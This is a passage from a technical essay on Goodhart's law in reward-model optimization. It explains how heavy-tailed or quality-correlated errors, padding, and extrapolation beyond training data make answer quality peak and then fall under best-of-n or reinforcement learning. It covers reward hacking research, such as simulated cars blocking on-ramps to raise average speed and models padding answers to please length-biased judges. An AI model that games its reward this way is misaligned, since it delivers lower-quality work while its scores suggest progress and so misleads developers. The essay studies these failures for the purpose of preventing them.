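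With this proxy, average quality would therefore peak at 0.92 with best-of-7, then fall to 0.37 with best-of-100 and about 0.01 with best-of-500. Testing the proxy on ordinary answers might not reveal the problem, since a random sample of 50 answers has a 61% chance of containing no errors.

The slight recovery at a minimum of 990 happens only because the errors stop at 1,000. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies *heavy-tailed* errors, which have no such ceiling. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so if two strangers together own ten billion dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. Similarly, an enormous score is probably the result of one enormous error. The paper also treats a bounded error as heavy-tailed in practice if it can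 be large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well.

They prove two results about the average quality of answers that score at least *t*, assuming that error and quality are independent:

- If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense) and large errors are sufficiently more common than equally large values of quality, average quality returns to its unselected level as *t* grows (Theorem 5).
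- If quality has no upper limit and large errors become rare fast enough, as normal ones do, average quality grows without limit (Theorem 6).

Comparing an answer of quality 1 with one of quality 0 shows why the tail matters. To reach a minimum score of 10, the better answer needs an error of at least 9 and the worse one needs an error of at least 10. The table shows how many times as likely the better answer is to pass.

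| Distribution of errors | Minimum score 2 | Minimum score 4 | Minimum score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 7.0 | 43 | about 15,000 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, chance of exceeding *x* is x^(−2.5) for *x* above 1 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

With normal errors, the ratio of a better answer's chance of passing to a worse answer's keeps growing as the minimum score rises. With exponential errors, the ratio stays the same, so raising the minimum further makes no difference. With power-law errors, which are heavy-tailed, the ratio shrinks towards 1. Good and bad answers then become almost equally likely to pass, so the selected answers are almost no better than unselected ones.

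El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) calculate how average quality changes with the score when quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. With exponential errors, average quality rises and then levels off. With power-law errors, it rises, falls sharply and returns to its starting level. Independent errors can therefore make average quality peak and then fall, but only if very large errors are common enough.

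### Do reward models make errors this large?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores for the chatbot's texts were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for random strings. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores for random strings had heavy tails.

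Random samples can easily miss the most extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. If 1% of a chatbot's responses were the best string they found, the chatbot would move about 13 nats from its natural responses, further than best-of-60,000 does, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03 points. If the scores were heavy-tailed, a much smaller move could have raised the average far more.

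This is moderately good evidence against heavy tails in these two models, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and a light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error without proving it. Newer reward models may also behave differently. Still, if errors are usually light-tailed, the independent-error theory can't explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are related, although they also consider that the OpenAI reward models Gao and colleagues used may have had heavier tails.

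### When quality falls below its starting level

Independent errors, even heavy-tailed ones, can bring average quality back down to the average for natural responses but no lower, provided that a higher score never makes the developer less likely to keep an answer. A better answer always needs a smaller error to reach the same score, so its advantage in the last table can shrink towards 1 but never below it.

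The proof is short. Let k(u) be the chance that the developer keeps an answer with score *u*, which never decreases as *u* rises. An answer of quality *v* then survives with probability p(v) = E[k(v + X)]. Because the error is independent of quality, good and bad answers draw their errors from the same distribution, so p(v) never decreases as *v* rises. Now pick two answers at random, with qualities V₁ and V₂. The better one is at least as likely to survive, so

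(V₁ − V₂) × (p(V₁) − p(V₂)) ≥ 0.

Multiplying this out and taking the average gives 2(E[V p(V)] − E[V] E[p(V)]) ≥ 0, and therefore

E[V p(V)] / E[p(V)] ≥ E[V].

The left side is the average quality of the answers that survive, and the right side is the average for all answers. The proof holds whatever the shape of the error's distribution, as long as the averages exist and some answers survive. It also covers best-of-n, where k(u) is the chance that all the other answers score lower.

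The result gives researchers a simple test. If best-of-n makes answers worse than the model's natural responses, the proxy's errors must be related to quality. If quality rises and then falls but stays above its starting level, the errors may or may not be related to quality. The test is weaker for reinforcement learning, because training can damage a model in ways unrelated to the proxy's errors, such as by making its writing repetitive.

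Suppose the enormous errors in the earlier example occur only in bad answers but still affect 1% of all answers. With a minimum score of 1, average quality is 0.96, almost as high as before. If the minimum is any higher, only bad answers with errors pass, and average quality falls to −1, the lowest possible.

This could happen if a reward model gave very high scores to confident fabrications, which are never good answers. It could also happen if one feature affected both the error and the quality. For example, excessive length may raise the error, because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, and lower the quality, because readers miss the main point.

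El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the damage can be unlimited even if the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of quality. In their example, very large errors are more common among worse answers, so stronger selection for high scores picks worse and worse answers.

Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when errors are related to quality, a lighter error tail can make high-scoring answers worse. In their example, answers with larger errors have lower quality, and the average quality of answers that score above a high threshold *m* is about (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger *b* means a lighter tail. Average quality starts at 1. If η is 1, a threshold of 10 lowers it to about 0.01 when *b* is 3 and about 0.0001 when *b* is 5.

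Errors that are related to quality produce a peak only if that relation changes as scores get higher. If quality and error follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, average quality changes linearly with the score, so it either always rises or always falls. Majka and El-Mhamdi's results for this case imply that it always rises if quality varies more than the error.

The assumption that error is independent of quality is hard to defend for real proxies. In the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a blog post that grew into Kwa and colleagues' paper, one reader argues that a proxy usually fails in particular kinds of situation rather than at random. The post's authors agree that independence is a strong assumption. They chose it to show that optimization can fail even when error and quality are unrelated, and one of them considers extremal Goodhart more important overall.

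Another reader objects to calling a return to the starting level "catastrophic". The authors reply that they were echoing "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model losing one skill while it learns another. They also point out that such a return would mean all the work of aligning a model had achieved nothing.

### Length that accompanies quality

Causal Goodhart can occur even when a feature predicts quality well. In Gao and colleagues' example, informativeness makes answers both longer and better. A reward model trained on such answers may learn to reward length, and a language model trained on its scores may then write longer answers that are no more informative.

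Suppose each useful fact takes 30 words and adds one point of quality, and the reward model has learned to give one point for every 30 words.

| Answer | Useful facts | Words | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 150 | 5 | 5 |
| Long | 10 | 300 | 10 | 10 |
| Short, then padded | 5 | 300 | 10 | 5 |

The score is exactly right for the first two answers. Padding the short answer raises its score by five points without improving its quality. The natural feature curve rises with length because longer answers contain more facts, while the controlled curve for padding is flat.

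Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish *selecting* on a measure from *intervening* to change it. Best-of-n only selects. If it picks a 300-word answer from a model's natural responses, that answer will probably contain more facts than a 150-word one. Some natural answers are long because they are wordy, so quality will still fall short of the score, but only through the regressional effect.

Reinforcement learning can go further, because the model can learn new ways to make an answer longer. Padding is probably easier to learn than finding five more relevant facts. When He and colleagues rewarded length, their model's reasoning eventually became more repetitive, which fits this explanation.

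Manheim and Garrabrant compare this kind of intervention to a teacher changing students' grades. The grades go up, the students learn nothing, and the grades no longer show who has learned the most. A developer could instead change the shared cause by training the model to include more useful facts. Answers would become longer and better. But if every answer had about ten useful facts, most of the remaining variation in length would come from wordiness, and length would become a poor guide to quality.

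Caution can work the same way. Careful writers may check facts more often and hedge more, which would make hedged answers more accurate on average. But adding "probably" to a careless answer does not correct its mistakes.

Causal Goodhart alone produces a plateau. In the example, quality stays at 5 however much padding the model adds. Quality falls only if the padding also does harm, for example by wasting the reader's time or hiding an important warning.

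### Do judges reward filler?

Optimizing a model for a proxy encourages padding only if the proxy rewards it. Soumik tested whether five AI judges reward padding, using the two kinds of length difference described earlier. In 50 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash had expanded an answer without adding new facts. In another 25, the shorter answer was a complete one cut short.

The table shows each judge's preference for the longer answer in the first set, on the same scale from −1 to 1, and how often the judge chose the complete answer in the second set. The "detailed" prompt told the judge to reason step by step and rate five criteria.

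| Judge | Longer answer, simple prompt | Longer answer, detailed prompt | Complete answer, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.44 | 0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.14 | 100% |

The last column can't show whether a judge responds to content or just length, because a judge that only counted words would also choose the complete answer every time. The filler pairs are more informative. With the simple prompt, three of the five judges clearly favoured the longer answer, so training a model on their choices would probably reward padding.

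With the detailed prompt, all five favoured the longer answer. Asking a judge to think harder therefore doesn't reliably stop it from rewarding filler. This may be because completeness was one of the five criteria, and a longer answer may look more complete even when it adds no facts.

The numbers are rough. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of only six pairs out of 50. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so a preference for the longer answer there was a preference for the original. Soumik ran the tests in 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

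Soumik did not test the filler pairs on readers. Some expansions may have made an answer clearer, in which case the judges were right to prefer them. If others made it worse, a judge that favoured them would push a model towards lower quality.

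## Extremal Goodhart: leaving the range where more was better

A reward model can overrate long answers even if nobody pads them. Suppose people compared answers of 50 to 250 words and usually preferred the longer one because it was better. The reward model would learn to score longer answers higher, and nothing in its training data would show at what length answers stop improving.

If optimization then pushes answers past that point, the result is *extremal Goodhart*. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare it to extrapolating a trend beyond the data and warn that the proxy may show no sign of failing while optimization is weak.

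Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. They imagine training data in which "a feature like answer length always indicates a higher quality answer", so the reward model rewards length everywhere, although at some point "selecting on longer answers no longer improves quality". Taken literally, this means that quality stops improving, not that it gets worse. In a footnote, however, they report seeing the problem in other experiments, where optimized models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

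### A straight line fitted to short answers

Let L be an answer's length in hundreds of words, and suppose that

quality = 6L − L².

The first term is the benefit of extra content, and the second is the cost to the reader, which grows faster. Quality is 5 at 100 words, peaks at 9 at 300 words and returns to 0 at 600. The lengths of the model's natural responses are normally distributed with a mean of 150 words and a standard deviation of 50, so only about 1 in 740 responses is longer than 300 words.

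A developer who fits the best straight line to these natural responses gets the proxy

score = 2 + 3L.

The proxy score's correlation with quality is 0.97. The score minus the quality is (L − 1)(L − 2), where L is the answer's length in hundreds of words. The score is therefore exactly right at 100 and 200 words and 0.25 points too low at 150, but it is 2 points too high at 300 words and 8.75 points too high at 450.

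The table shows what happens if training on this score raises the average length and leaves the spread unchanged.

| Average length (words) | 150 | 300 | 450 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 6.5 | 11 | 15.5 | 20 |
| Average quality | 6.5 | 8.75 | 6.5 | −0.25 |

The first 150 extra words raise quality by 2.25 points, and the next 150 lower it by the same amount. The score rises by 4.5 points at every step, so a developer who watches only the score sees steady progress. The example contains no random error and no padding, so regressional and causal Goodhart do not contribute to the drop in quality.

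### Selection stops near the peak

With this proxy, best-of-n picks the longest of *n* answers. The largest of *n* draws from a normal distribution is on average about Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/n)) standard deviations above the mean, a good approximation from Chen and Tyler (1999). Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. The table applies this formula to the example.

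| Answers drawn | 1 | 10 | 500 | 60,000 | 650 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of the chosen answer | 150 | 230 | 300 | 360 | 450 |
| Average quality of the chosen answer | 6.5 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 6.7 |

With best-of-500, quality is almost exactly at its peak. Even with 60,000 draws, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, it would be only 0.4 points lower. Reaching an average of 450 words, six standard deviations above the natural average, takes about 650 million draws. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives a simpler bound, that the average maximum of n draws is never more than √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the natural average. This bound shows that reaching 450 words takes at least 66 million draws.

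*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that selection changes the shape of the distribution as well as its average. Best-of-500 does slightly better here than training that moves the average to 300 words (9.0 against 8.75) because the chosen answers vary less in length.

Training can reach 450 words with far fewer answers, because each update starts where the last one ended. Suppose every round moved the average to the length of the longest of ten answers and kept the spread the same. Each round would add about 77 words, so four rounds would take the average past 450 words, using 40 answers per prompt instead of 650 million. Real training uses many more updates, each much smaller.

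A developer who tested the proxy with best-of-500 would therefore see nearly the best possible quality and might conclude that the proxy was safe to train on. The only warning would be that the answers had a quality of 9 when the score predicted about 11.

### How far real training moves length

Singhal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning clearly lengthened answers in all their settings. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two small models against a reward model and tested them on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Qwen3-4B's average answer grew from 737 tokens to 1,993, and its length-adjusted win rate fell from 40.1% to 33.9%. Qwen3-8B's average answer grew from 778 tokens to 1,670, but its win rate rose from 50.2% to 53.5%.

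Both models improved a lot on a second test, which makes no adjustment for length. The smaller model's fall may therefore depend on how heavily AlpacaEval penalizes length.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions lengthened its answers by an average of 87 words, or 1.9 standard deviations, until many reached the maximum length allowed. Citations and legal jargon, which had been almost absent, became common in some answers. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed close to zero. The length limit may have kept the true reward from falling.

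So training does take answers out of the range where they started, but quality doesn't always fall when it does.

### The true curve bends and the proxy does not

In the length example, quality falls because the proxy leaves out a term. We can rewrite the quality curve around the natural average of 150 words as

quality = 6.75 + 3(L − 1.5) − (L − 1.5)².

The straight line leaves out the last term, which is only 0.25 for an answer one standard deviation from the average but 9 for an answer of 450 words. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *model insufficiency*. The relation between length and quality is the same everywhere, but the proxy is too simple to capture it, and its error is too small to notice in ordinary data.

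They separate this from a *change in regime*, where the relation between the proxy and quality is itself different in another range. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Something similar could happen if the first 250 words of an answer added facts and the rest repeated them because the model had no more to add. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest version, the gap between quality and the proxy changes by a fixed amount at a threshold. Quality can then drop once and resume rising with the proxy, so a developer might see a dip instead of a lasting fall.

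### Limits on what is possible

Quality can also fall when the relation between proxy and quality is a straight line throughout, if no answer can be extreme in every way at once. Suppose the proxy score and quality each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and no answer can have score² + quality² above 25. This limit excludes only about 1 answer in 5,000, so it would hardly affect the correlation in ordinary data.

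| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.8 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality predicted by the trend | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Highest possible quality | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Average quality | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0 |

Up to a score of 3, the limit makes almost no difference and quality follows the trend. Beyond about 4, the trend predicts answers that can't exist. The answer with the highest possible score is no better than an average one.

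Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same mechanism in small simulated worlds, such as a grid that an agent has to cross. They describe each strategy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible strategies then form a solid with flat faces, and the proxy and the true reward each rise steadily through it, each in its own direction. Training moves the strategy in the proxy's direction. If the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward also rises at first. Once the strategy reaches a face, it can only keep raising the proxy by moving along that face, and the true reward may fall in this new direction.

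In their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell 19.3% of the time. Falls were less likely when the two directions were close together. The researchers drew the rewards at random, so we can't use this percentage to estimate how often the same thing happens with reward models trained on human choices. But the experiments do show that quality can peak even when both rewards are linear.

### Qualities that the proxy leaves out

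*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several qualities that all draw on a limited resource, and a proxy that counts only some of them. In its example, the true value of a content recommendation system is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four amounts can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

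Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being.

| | Start | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and engagement (each) | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Diversity and well-being (each) | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Proxy | 2 | 10 | 14.1 |
| True value | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |

At first the trade is good, because a small loss of diversity and well-being frees enough of the resource for a large gain in revenue and engagement. By the midpoint, the gains and losses are equal. After that, each extra unit of revenue is worth less than the diversity and well-being lost to get it, and the system ends up worse than it started.

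Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization settles at one state, every quality the proxy omits will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could give up a little more of that quality to raise the proxy. They also prove that the loss can be as large as you like if one of the omitted qualities can fall far enough and, roughly speaking, any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. The result holds for every optimization method that keeps raising the proxy towards its highest possible value.

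For a chatbot, the resource could be the maximum length of an answer or the reader's attention. In *Better Call Reward*, for example, an answer already at the maximum length can add a citation only by dropping something else. But improving one quality of an answer doesn't always make another worse. Many vague answers could become shorter, clearer and more accurate at once, and the theory applies only when no such improvements are left.

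This explanation can also overlap with the bent curve. In the length example, quality may start to fall because long answers use up the reader's attention. The difference between the two explanations matters when a developer tries to fix the proxy. Collecting ratings of longer answers would show the developer where quality starts to fall if the raters notice the burden, but not if they skim the answers and reward them for looking thorough.

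### Is 450 words extreme?

In the example, 450 words is extreme only because the developer fitted the proxy to answers that averaged 150 words. That length isn't extreme in general, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median answer was 478 words when nobody asked it to be brief.

The reward model's training data and the language model's natural responses may also cover different ranges. If people had compared answers from many models, including some 600-word answers, the reward model could have learned that 450 words is too many. Training might then make the language model's answers much longer than its natural ones without any extremal effect.

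The score doesn't have to be extreme either. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with only three possible answers.

| Answer | Natural share | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| B | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| C | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

The correlation between score and quality is 0.88 because C is so rare. C is the worst answer but has the highest score, only 0.02 above A's. Average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.84 with best-of-4, as A replaces B, then falls to 0.73 with best-of-20 and 0.47 with best-of-100, as C replaces A. "Extremal" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because the failure depends on C being too rare in ordinary data to affect the correlation, rather than on its score being extreme.

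This example also shows that selection alone can sometimes cause the fall. One in 50 natural responses is C, whereas in the length example only about one in a billion reaches 450 words.

### A proxy that peaks too late

A proxy that bends can still fail. Suppose the developer replaces the straight line with

score = 1 + 4.5L − 0.5L².

This proxy's error is half that of the straight line at every length, and its correlation with quality among natural responses is 0.99. But it peaks at 450 words instead of 300. Training would triple the length of answers, from 150 words to 450, without improving their quality, which is 6.75 at both lengths.

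This is still extremal Goodhart, since the proxy works well for natural responses and fails beyond their range. But the damage is limited because the score stops rewarding length at 450 words, while the straight line would still reward it at 600 words or 6,000. In this example, any proxy that peaks between 150 and 450 words makes the model's answers better than they were before training. A developer therefore needs the proxy to turn down near the best length, though it doesn't have to be exact.

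That may be hard to learn from natural responses. A 250-word response is longer than about 98% of them, yet at that length the bent proxy differs from true quality by less than 0.4 points. Ordinary disagreement between raters could easily hide a gap that small. According to *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), earlier corrections for length bias typically either ignored the shape of the relation between length and reward or assumed a straight line.

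### When quality already falls in ordinary answers

Now suppose the natural responses average 250 words instead of 150, again with a standard deviation of 50. About 16% of them are past the peak, so the data include the downturn. A straight line fitted to them still slopes upwards, by 1 point per hundred words, and correlates with quality at 0.82. Best-of-10 raises average quality from 8.5 to 8.8, but best-of-500 lowers it to 7.9. Manheim and Garrabrant would still count this as extremal Goodhart, because their definition includes proxies that someone chose to make too simple. But the developer could have avoided it by fitting a curve to the same data.

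If natural responses average 300 words, the best straight line is flat, so it doesn't reward length. Quality can still fall if the raters overvalue length. Suppose they add 2 points for every hundred words, so that their ratings follow 8L − L². A reward model that matches these ratings exactly will peak at 400 words, and training on it will lower quality from 9 to 8. This is not an extremal effect, because the ratings were already wrong about ordinary answers.

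Increasing a feature such as length does sometimes seem to start making answers worse within the natural range, for example in Su and colleagues' maths tests and Teja and colleagues' questions about pictures. A reward model trained on enough examples like these could learn to score shorter answers higher.

A feature curve that rises and falls is therefore not enough to diagnose extremal Goodhart. It isn't necessary either, since Karwowski and colleagues found falls where both rewards were straight lines. A developer can look for the effect more directly by having people rate answers from before and after training. If the proxy agrees with the raters about the earlier answers but overrates the longest of the later ones, it has probably failed outside its range. If it already overrates long answers from before training, the fault predates training.

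## Why a correlated proxy fails under strong optimization

Before training on a reward model, a developer would normally check that its scores agree with ratings of the model's current answers. The straight-line score in the length example passes this check easily, with a correlation of 0.97. Training on it can still undo all the improvement in quality and then make the answers worse than they were at the start. The argument for why this can happen has three premises and a conclusion:

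1. Developers measure the correlation between score and quality on natural responses.
2. Optimization changes which responses the model gives, and strong optimization makes very rare responses common.
3. Very rare responses have almost no influence on the correlation, so a high correlation puts almost no limit on how bad they can be.
4. A high correlation is therefore no assurance that quality will keep rising with the score.

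In the length example, about one natural response in a billion is longer than 450 words. If all of those had a quality of −1,000, the correlation would still be 0.97. But a model trained to average 450 words would give such responses half the time, so its average quality would be about −500. The correlation would also be 0.97 if their quality were +1,000. The argument therefore shows that a high correlation is no reason to be confident that quality will hold up, but it doesn't predict that quality will fall.

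Even with the original quality curve, training can eliminate or reverse the correlation between length and quality. Among answers from a model trained to average 300 words, the correlation is zero. At an average of 450 words, it is −0.97, so the longer of two answers is usually worse.

### A definition of reward hacking

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turns this argument into a definition. For a chatbot, a score is an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation *r* with true quality across the original model's answers. *Reward hacking* occurs when a model optimized for such a proxy gives answers of lower true quality, on average, than the original model.

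One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The designer wants short journeys and rewards average speed, which is a good proxy as long as people drive normally. The trained cars block the on-ramps. This raises the average speed because traffic on the highway moves faster, but the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so nothing in their driving showed that average speed could rise without journeys getting shorter.

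Requiring a positive correlation rules out cases where the score was never a sensible proxy, such as a score that is the negative of true quality. The comparison with the original model is more debatable, because a model could lose all the quality it gained from training without this counting as reward hacking. In the length example, quality peaks at an average of 300 words, but reward hacking begins only beyond 450, where quality drops below its starting level.

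### How far the correlation guarantees improvement

A correlation does offer some protection while the model stays close to its natural responses. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

(gain in quality) / σ_Q ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in score) / σ_S − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

where σ_Q and σ_S are the standard deviations of quality and score among natural responses. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is another measure of how far the model has moved. It uses the same probability ratios as KL divergence, but averages the ratios themselves instead of their logarithms and then subtracts 1, so it grows much faster when once-rare answers become common.

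To prove the theorem, let *q* and *s* be an answer's quality and score, each measured in standard deviations from the natural average. Among natural responses, the difference s − rq has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r². Optimization multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor *w*, so the new average of the difference is E[(w − 1)(s − rq)], taken over natural responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(E[(w − 1)²]) × √(1 − r²), and E[(w − 1)²] is χ². So the average score can exceed *r* times the average quality by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), which rearranges into the theorem.

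In the length example, 1 − r² is 1/19 and σ_Q is 1.54. Raising the average length by *k* standard deviations without changing the spread raises the score by *k* standard deviations and gives χ² = e^(k²) − 1. The table compares the gain the theorem guarantees with the actual gain.

| Average length (words) | 200 | 225 | 250 | 300 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
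| Guaranteed gain in quality | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | −28 | −24 million |
| Actual gain in quality | 1.25 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 | 0 |

The guarantee holds only up to about 255 words, or 2.1 standard deviations, while quality keeps rising until 3 standard deviations. The guarantee is conservative because it must hold for every quality curve with the same correlation. A developer who stopped at 255 words would still get about nine tenths of the possible improvement.

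No theorem could extend the guarantee in this example using the correlation alone. Another quality curve has the same natural average, spread and correlation, but under it training to 255 words gains nothing. It gives an answer 9.4 points at 250 words, 8.9 at 300 and −7 at 350, where the original curve gives 8.75. Between 50 and 300 words, the two curves always differ by less than a point. Only about one natural response in 740 is longer than 300 words, so a developer with a few hundred rated answers would struggle to tell which curve was true.

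### From the feature curve to the optimization curve

The length example also shows how a feature curve produces an optimization curve. Moving the average of a normal distribution by *k* standard deviations, with the same spread, produces a KL divergence of k²/2 nats. This is also the smallest KL divergence that can raise a straight-line score by that amount. The shift changes average quality by 1.5k − 0.25k². If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, then *k* is √2 × d, and

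gain in quality = d(2.12 − 0.5d).

The gain peaks at 2.25 points when *d* is 2.12 (4.5 nats) and returns to zero at 18 nats. Best-of-n follows a similar curve here and peaks at about *n* = 500, which is 5.2 nats by the usual formula.

The 2.12 comes from the slope of the feature curve around 150 words, and the 0.5 comes from its bend. The correlation r determines only the initial slope of the optimization curve, which is √2 × r × σ_Q whenever a developer raises the score with as little KL divergence as possible. In this example, a perfect proxy would start with a slope of 2.18, barely steeper than 2.12.

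How sharply the quality curve bends determines where quality peaks but hardly affects the correlation. If the curve bent half as much, the correlation would rise from 0.97 to 0.99, a difference a developer might attribute to chance. The peak would move from 300 words to 450, and from 4.5 nats to 18.

### The laws that Gao and colleagues fitted

In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that an equation of this form fitted their measurements of best-of-n. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote most of the answers. With the original model's average gold score set to zero, the gold score followed

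best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β are positive constants that they fitted separately for each method. They chose the best-of-n equation after seeing results only up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the equation predicted the new scores well. This is much stronger support than a good fit to data they already had.

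The reinforcement learning law probably fails near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. After its peak, it falls more gradually than the best-of-n law. Under the best-of-n law, the whole gain has disappeared once *d* is twice its value at the peak. Under the reinforcement learning law, with natural logarithms, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the value at the corresponding peak. In KL divergence, these points are 4 and 7.4 times the peak values.

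For both methods, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, so a larger one allowed more optimization before the gold score began to fall. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, and the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart. Similarly, in the length example, the bend produces β and the imperfect correlation slightly lowers α. But the matching equations don't show that length caused the fall in their experiments. The same shape could appear whenever quality bends in the direction the proxy pushes, whether that direction is length, flattery or a mixture of many features.

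These experiments are now four years old and used models that would be considered tiny today. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a similar design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. They find that the gain in quality is roughly proportional to

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the limit on KL divergence. The law fits their results closely, with an R² of 97% to 99%.

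The K part follows from the fact that, if quality is normally distributed among natural responses, a model within K nats of them can't raise quality by more than σ_Q × √(2K), even with a perfect proxy. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of that many normally distributed answers is only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average, which explains the M part.

Extra comparisons therefore help slowly, since going from 3,000 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 25%. The law levels off instead of falling because it describes the gain achievable with a given amount of data. A developer who keeps optimizing past that level can still lose quality.

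Direct preference optimization trains the language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this and similar methods also produce worse answers when the model moves too far from its starting point.

### Does quality have only one peak?

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a theorem about how average quality changes as optimization gets stronger. It covers best-of-n and other methods with a single setting that controls how strongly they favour high scores. The theorem assumes that quality is bounded and, roughly, that turning up the setting always shifts probability from lower-scoring answers to higher-scoring ones. Under these conditions, as the setting is turned up, average quality either keeps moving in one direction or changes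 direction exactly once.

This leaves four possible curves. Khalaf and colleagues tell them apart by how quality changes with the score at the two ends of the ranking.

| Higher score among the lowest-scoring answers | Higher score among the highest-scoring answers | Average quality under stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Keeps rising |
| Better | Worse | Rises, then falls |
| Worse | Better | Falls, then rises |
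| Worse | Worse | Keeps falling |

Compared with a single answer, best-of-2 changes average quality by exactly twice the covariance between quality and the answer's percentile rank by score. If that covariance is positive, quality rises at first, so only the first two rows are possible. Which of them applies depends on the highest-scoring answers, which barely affect the correlation between score and quality.

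Khalaf and colleagues demonstrated the case in the second row with 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt. They made the proxy equal to true quality for most responses but reversed the relationship among the top-scoring ones. Average quality rose and then fell as *n* increased.

The theorem is too general as stated, because bounded quality doesn't rule out several turning points. For example, the lowest-scoring half of answers could have quality 0, the next 49% quality 1, the next 0.99% quality 0 and the top 0.01% quality 1.

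| Answers drawn | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality of the chosen answer | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The conclusion may fail if quality rises, falls and rises again as the score increases, but it holds if quality changes direction at most once. That seems a reasonable assumption for length, where answers go from too short to too long. It is less safe for a reward model that combines many features and could go wrong in several places.

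Khalaf and colleagues call their theorem the "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it doesn't prove that reward hacking is inevitable. Steady improvement is one of the four cases, and nothing in the theorem makes it unlikely. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a simple example of an imperfect proxy that does no harm. If a score is always two points too high, it still ranks every answer correctly, so stronger selection can't lower quality.

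### Can anyone predict the peak?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can tell in advance at what point a proxy will fail under optimization. That point depends on how the proxy's largest errors compare with the largest values of true quality, which nobody can write down as a formula. They conclude that developers need to limit optimization itself.

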